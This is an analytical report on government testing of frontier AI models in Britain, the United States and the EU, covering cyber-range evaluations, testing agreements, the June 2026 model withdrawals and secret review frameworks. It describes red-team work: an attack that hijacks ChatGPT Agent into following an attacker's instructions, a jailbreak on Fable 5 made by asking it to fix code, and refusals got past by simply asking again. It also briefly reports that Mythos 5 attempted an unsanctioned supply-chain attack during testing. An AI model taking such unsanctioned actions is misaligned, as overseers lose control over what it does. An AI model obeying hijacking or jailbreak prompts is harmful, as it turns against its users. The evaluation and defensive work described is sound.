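AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to inform ministers about the risks of advanced AI and research remedies, but it cannot license or ban a model. In mid-2026 AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October, nearly twice that annual budget. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models.

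CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement gives no figures for staff or budget, but Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. That is a small fraction of what the UK's AISI receives, and CAISI also publishes less than AISI does.

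Other governments, including those of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, have similar bodies. Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some of these institutes have run joint tests, for example on how models behave in different languages, but few could build a demanding cyber test alone.

### From the agreement to the published result

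The institute and the developer first sign an agreement. The American institute (now CAISI) signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not cover other frontier companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, when CAISI also announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements. In Britain these documents are often memoranda of understanding, which record both sides' intentions but usually can't be enforced in court.

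The developer then gives CAISI a version of the model. According to NIST, this version frequently has its safeguards reduced or removed, as capability tests require. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

Testers can have very little time. AISI's test of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That was enough because the model succeeded, but if it had failed, AISI would have had little time to find out why.

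After the test, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change and when to release the model. The public may learn the results much later or not at all. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the launch, and its results for GPT-6 Astra on the same network nearly three months after OpenAI released that model. Software users and network defenders could still act on the published results, but these came too late to influence either launch.

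### The cyber ranges, from April to December 2026

AISI's best-known findings come from its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. The first, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended corporate network that a model must complete 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

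Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. It failed on AISI's other range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that led to the industrial equipment, so AISI learned almost nothing about the model's skill with that equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete an AISI range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says AISI's finding suggests that the gains were not limited to one family of models. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to an AISI post quoted in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six successes in ten on The Last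 Ones could easily be due to chance, so the Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress.

AISI has repeatedly underestimated that progress. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities, measured by the length of the tasks they could complete, were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even that rate.

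| Published | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
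| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Models had beaten both older ranges, so AISI needed a harder target. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it has separate account-management systems for its corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to recover the scrambled password, or "hash", of the main administrator account in the research network. AISI gave it no other instructions about how to proceed.

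The two Astra models analysed network protocols, formed hypotheses about weaknesses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

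Twelve straight successes also set a limit on how much luck could have contributed. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of 12 successes is *p*^12. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p*^12 = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore very probably succeeds more than three times in four on this network under these conditions. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes give a similar lower bound of 76%, but it applies only to runs that finish.

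The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in setting up the router let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

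The router mistake weakens the result as evidence about a perfectly configured network, but real companies make such mistakes too, and finding one that nobody planted is a useful skill for an attacker. The lack of defenders seems more important, since a security team would have many chances to notice something during a 15-hour run. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. Other omissions could make the models look weaker than they are. Better software tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

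Irregular, a private security company, had reached a more reassuring conclusion about one of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI's result shows why a government shouldn't rely on one tester's negative result. It doesn't prove that Irregular was wrong, because the two testers may have hardened their targets differently and given the model different tools.

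The findings supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences. The AI Security Institute expects to test other companies' frontier models later, so Zero Energy can't yet show whether OpenAI's rivals have the same ability.

### Two tests that led to repairs

The case for cooperation is strongest when a tester finds a flaw in a developer's safeguards and the developer fixes it. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI, which had received early access, attacked the product after its release and found two security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, so that it follows the attacker's instructions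 instead of the user's.

The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. In an account published that September, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's persistence was decisive because OpenAI's own staff had seen the flaws and misjudged them.

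Meanwhile, AISI was attacking the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that didn't refuse, and let it see the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software or retrained its filters in response to some of them. A tester with an ordinary account could have found some of these weaknesses, but would have had to guess which layer of protection had failed.

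A fix can also stop working when the developer trains its next model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes one remedy, retesting new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. An institute with continuing access could run that check independently.

### Testing Chinese models without an agreement

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can download the model and test it without asking anyone. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI did this with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models generally performed worse, especially on software engineering and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times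 as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.

The capability and hijacking results are the most useful of these. Refusals matter less in a downloadable model because users can remove them. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the commerce secretary used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI. Even without a commercial stake in the results, a government tester may work for politicians who prefer a particular outcome.

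AISI has tested Chinese models mainly to learn how much time defenders have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges, it was about seven months behind. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones. It sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past most refusals by asking again.

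These models were also cheap to run. An attempt at The Last Ones using the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding.

If the gap of four to seven months still held, people could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its measurements can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026, and the same caution applies to the jump to Astra. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true gap may have been slightly smaller than AISI measured.

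### What a government tester has and lacks

Classified knowledge is a government's clearest advantage over private testers, and both the NCSC's part in Zero Energy and CAISI's classified testing draw on it. Private testers can hire people who once had access to it, but those people may not be free to use it.

A public institute can also compare models from different companies, as AISI has done by running the same tasks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese developers. A company that tests only its own model can't tell whether a high score is alarming or ordinary. Comparison lets the institute notice when a capability has spread, as AISI did when GPT-5.5 showed a capability it had already seen in Mythos Preview. It also lets the government warn a whole industry without revealing one developer's secrets.

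Government testing is commercially independent of developers, but not completely. Neither institute depends on fees from the companies it tests. However, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and £100 million from the Treasury. A government that accepts such gifts risks losing them if it quarrels with the donors. Officials can also have past ties to the companies. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team before she became one of the prime minister's advisers.

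Staff pay and time are harder problems than computing power, at least for cyber tests. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, far less than the salaries of the people who spent five months preparing the range. AISI pays above normal government rates but still has to compete with AI companies for such people. Computing power becomes a serious limit when a tester wants to fine-tune a very large model or study its internal workings. Public supercomputers don't help much with closed models, because the developer keeps the weights and decides what anyone may do with them.

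An institute also depends on the developer for information about training. For example, AISI's list of publications describes an October 2026 inquiry into why Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain during the institute's own testing. Records of the runs can show what the model did and what reasons it wrote down, but explaining why it tends to act that way may require knowing how it was trained.

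### When a developer says no

Developers have been slow to keep promises of access. In April 2024, about five months after the leading companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to cooperate, Politico reported that most of them had not yet let the British institute test their latest models before release. In 2025 Google told Time magazine that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge, which brought it bad publicity but no legal penalty.

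A company with a well-behaved model and a large safety team gains most from inviting the government in, because it gets free advice and a credible outside party that can vouch for the model. A company that has poor safeguards or is hurrying to catch up with competitors has much more to lose. Testing by agreement can work well with cooperative developers and still miss the models that most need it. The newer American framework asks developers for early access, and the Congressional Research Service lists refusal and too little time for review among its possible gaps.

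A developer can hinder testing without refusing outright. It can hand over the model four days before a deadline, supply an early version, keep some safeguards on, or decline to explain a strange result. The institute could complain publicly, but it would risk its access to the next model. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, written for PoliticsHome in October 2026, Taylor described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

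Evidence is mixed on whether this dependence softens the institutes' criticism. In May 2024 AISI reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it withheld the models' names. In its 2025 trends report, AISI said that experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. It again did not name the models. AISI may have had to leave out the names to get access, and the omission kept customers from learning which company had the weaker protections.

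The institutes have sometimes been blunter and named the model they criticized. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers reported that publicly known jailbreaks defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases. They added that this weakness was consistent with research on other systems. In October 2026 AISI also published its findings about Mythos 5's conduct, and Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5.2 before releasing it in November. There is no well-known case of a developer withdrawing from testing by either institute because of a critical report.

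AISI has also been willing to give its own government worrying news. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published the letter the next day. But it is easier for an institute to warn about the whole industry than about one company's product in the week of its launch. The Zero Energy results also did little to embarrass OpenAI, because the company had already rated its models Critical.

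Published reports can't show whether the institutes soften their findings, because they would do so by leaving things out. CAISI has done 40 evaluations but published far fewer reports, so outsiders can't check whether the unpublished findings are harsher. Without any new powers, each institute could state for every major release whether it had asked for the model, when it received it, how many days it had to test it and which requests the developer refused. Transluce has reserved a similar right to report refusals by OpenAI. Developers could still refuse, but their customers and legislators would know about it.

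## The United States' voluntary framework and the June 2026 withdrawals

No American law requires developers to let CAISI test their models. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and two weeks later OpenAI restricted a launch at the White House's request. Whether a developer can refuse a government test in practice now depends on what it thinks officials would do to its product afterwards.

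### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects classified government networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones.

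The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model whose only dangerous skill is in biology would not be covered.

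A developer can ask the government whether the framework covers a model in development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as press reports often say. The public gets the model later, and the order doesn't limit the length of the partners' head start. An earlier version reportedly gave the government 90 days, which the administration cut after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Thirty days is roughly the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate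 for most evaluations, and much longer than the four days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the order sets no minimum.

The order also attaches no consequence to a worrying result. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This promise is limited, because another clause preserves all the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives companies no enforceable rights, so a developer whose review dragged on for 60 days couldn't sue under it.

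### Two models withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

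On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China, usually about specific customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

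Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that could reach foreign military-intelligence users. The law firm considers both uses novel. Commerce had told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

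On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, which restored access to Mythos for about 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

### The finding behind the withdrawal

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

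The action therefore followed a safeguard test by a private company and wasn't based on the classified benchmark, which the order had commissioned only ten days earlier. Nobody disputed that the underlying model was very good at hacking. The question was whether a member of the public could now use that ability through Fable.

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the Amazon report didn't show Fable giving attackers anything new. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because success on easy flaws doesn't show what the same prompt would produce on a hard target. That would require trying the technique on tasks that only Mythos could do. Anthropic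 says the technique exposed no ability at that level but doesn't describe such a test.

Accounts of the finding also conflict. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the bypass gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen as minor and already known. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned in a letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, but that Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the account of Anthropic, which had the most to lose.

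The remedy was poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign spy, but export law let Commerce restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied while leaving the same vulnerable model available to every American.

To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is fair, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, even though a weakness in them had prompted the department to act.

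One cause of the dispute was that companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score high on the last, since asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge. A shared scale would have shown both sides where they disagreed, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

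### OpenAI waits for approval

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

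OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for broad release, and OpenAI launched it the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

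OpenAI had to wait for approval without a public standard to meet. On the day of the preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

### A framework finished in August and kept private

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. The next day it went over the contents with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and let it be known that the public would not see the document. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports several details from people who knew about the meetings:

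- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- The government would keep each model in a high-security environment during the review and log who used it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

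Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. The results are then more likely to apply to the product people use, but the testing happens late, after any internal use.

The framework's exclusion of open models creates a larger gap because nobody can recall published weights, though the risk is lower while those models remain months behind closed ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

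Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries in the industry that smaller companies may never volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Many smaller companies' current models are probably too weak to be covered, so the secrecy may do them little harm today. But a company planning a much stronger model needs to know whether to allow for a month's delay, and its largest rivals already know.

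### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licence is permission that a company must have before it can lawfully do something. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now need such permission in practice, even though the framework is officially voluntary. Its argument has three main premises:

1. The government has shown that it can take a leading model off the market.
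2. Other developers know this, so they treat a request as an implicit threat.
3. Developers wait for officials to approve a release, and officials influence who gets early access.

The withdrawal of Fable establishes the first premise, but the evidence for the second is circumstantial. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, against its commercial wishes, but only its executives know how much the letter influenced them. The third premise rests mainly on GPT-5.6. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports Google's July announcement that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, but early access alone doesn't show that Google needed approval.

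The government's formal reply is Section 3(c), which disclaims any licensing requirement. Axios' source gave a more practical reply, saying that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal, and that the government intervened because of what the model could do, not because it had decided to take a stricter approach. This is partly persuasive, because a threat can't have caused cooperation that began before it, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted a restricted launch it disliked.

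Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release, and the Commerce Department acted anyway, so the Center for American Progress goes too far in suggesting that the administration punishes companies for refusing its requests. Cooperating with a test doesn't protect other developers either, so their safest course is to get explicit approval before launching. Developers who reach that conclusion will behave much as they would under a licensing law.

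They might also decide to skip the review and risk a withdrawal. A full government review could delay a model by 30 days, while Anthropic's Fable was off the market for 19. A developer certain to face the same withdrawal could therefore still gain days on the market by skipping the review. But taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people does more damage than launching it late, and the next withdrawal could last much longer. A company can also use the review period to finish other work.

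Commerce required Anthropic to have a licence for foreign access between 12 and 30 June, but not for the release itself. OpenAI waited for an approval that no published law required. Both cases support the description "de facto licensing" for that summer, but it is less certain that the term also fits the August framework. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review, released a model as capable as Mythos and suffered no retaliation.

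Some critics want the government to do less. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that hiding the testing regime in a "black box" conflicts with the rule of law.

Others want Congress to replace the arrangement with a statute. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contains the framework for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026) objects in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants any power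 to restrict a model to come with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

Both groups object to officials using a power whose rules nobody else can read. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The concern is less abstract because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security reports speculation that officials were singling the company out. The restriction on GPT-5.6 weakens that suspicion a little, since OpenAI also had to wait. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order three days after launching.

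### What the government has reason to hide

Different parts of the American system are secret for different reasons, and some of the reasons are better than others.

| Part of the system | Status | Main reason for secrecy | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Classified | Developers could train for them, and attackers could learn from them | A check on whether the tasks are realistic |
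| Threshold for a covered model | Classified | A developer could aim just below it | Knowing which models the government will want to review |
| Review procedures | Unpublished, though the order doesn't classify them | Little that would help an attacker | Seeing whether officials treat companies equally |
| Criteria for trusted partners | None public | Details could reveal who holds powerful models | Grounds to challenge favouritism |
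| CAISI's test reports | Reportedly paused in June | Details could expose weaknesses | A comparison with other testers' results |

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark tasks than for the review procedures. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish how long a review normally takes, who decides the result and how a company can dispute it.

The administration has offered little public justification for going further than the order requires. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official answered that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. According to Conner's *The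 Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

CAISI had published a modest amount of evidence about models until the White House reportedly told it to pause its public reports while officials carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Anthropic's announcement about Fable shows what the public loses without those reports. It says in one sentence that CAISI liked the safeguards, but not what CAISI tried, how long it had or what got through. When CAISI doesn't publish its findings, the public may hear only the favourable ones that companies choose to quote.

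CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently a new name for CAISI. Closer contact could help the president's staff understand test results, but it could also let them influence which findings the centre pursues. Without published reports, outsiders would struggle to notice such influence.

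### One agency as examiner and judge

The NSA is a natural choice to run a cyber benchmark because it has some of the government's best hackers and classified knowledge of attack methods. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is too easy, or its testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, no outside expert can catch the mistake. The officials the director must consult can object, but the order doesn't give them a veto.

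The NSA may also want to use the models it evaluates. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If so, the agency might value early access for reasons unrelated to public safety, or prefer to keep a useful attack method secret. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the companies' customers can't read those limits.

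The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving part of the work to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The centres would provide a second technical check on the NSA's work without revealing the benchmark. However, they would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds many of them.

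### Keeping models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose tests could provide a second check, until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters report. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a more nationalistic explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model to AISI within the previous month.

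The security reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in American government networks, officials will want time to repair them before more people can use the model. That could justify a short delay in giving a close ally access, particularly if both governments could agree on how to protect the model. But if American agencies use most of the time before a launch, AISI may have too little left to test the model properly.

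In October the administration reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra before their release the following month. Conner writes that the framework's secrecy leaves several questions open, including whether it restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

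## Compulsory government testing and the power to stop a release

Voluntary testing fails when a developer or its government wants to keep a tester away, as AISI found in September 2026. A law can solve this by letting officials demand access to a model. A government can have this power without the power to act on what it finds, and vice versa. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, although the department had no general right to test them. The same month, OpenAI proposed that CAISI should test the most capable American models but have no power to stop their release.

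A law could attach any of six consequences to a worrying result, listed here from mildest to most severe:

1. Advice: the tester tells the developer what it found and suggests repairs.
2. Required disclosure: the developer must publish the finding and its response.
3. Delay: the release waits until the test is finished or a fixed period has passed.
4. Conditions: the developer may release the model only with certain safeguards or to certain customers.
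5. Refusal: the developer may not release the model.
6. Recall: the developer must withdraw a model that people already use.

### Europe can demand a model and recall it

The European Commission can already compel testing and stop a release. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is meeting its obligations, if the documents the office requested don't settle the matter. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Article 92 doesn't require routine testing before release, so a developer can launch a model that the office has never examined.

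Once the European Commission decides to investigate, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the weights, the source code, the system that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare its next model for the same tasks. Developers that refuse access face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

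Under Article 93, the Commission can act on the results by ordering a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It normally holds a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A dangerous model will often meet both conditions, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks. A developer might still challenge the ban in court, arguing that such a strong power should appear in the Act itself.

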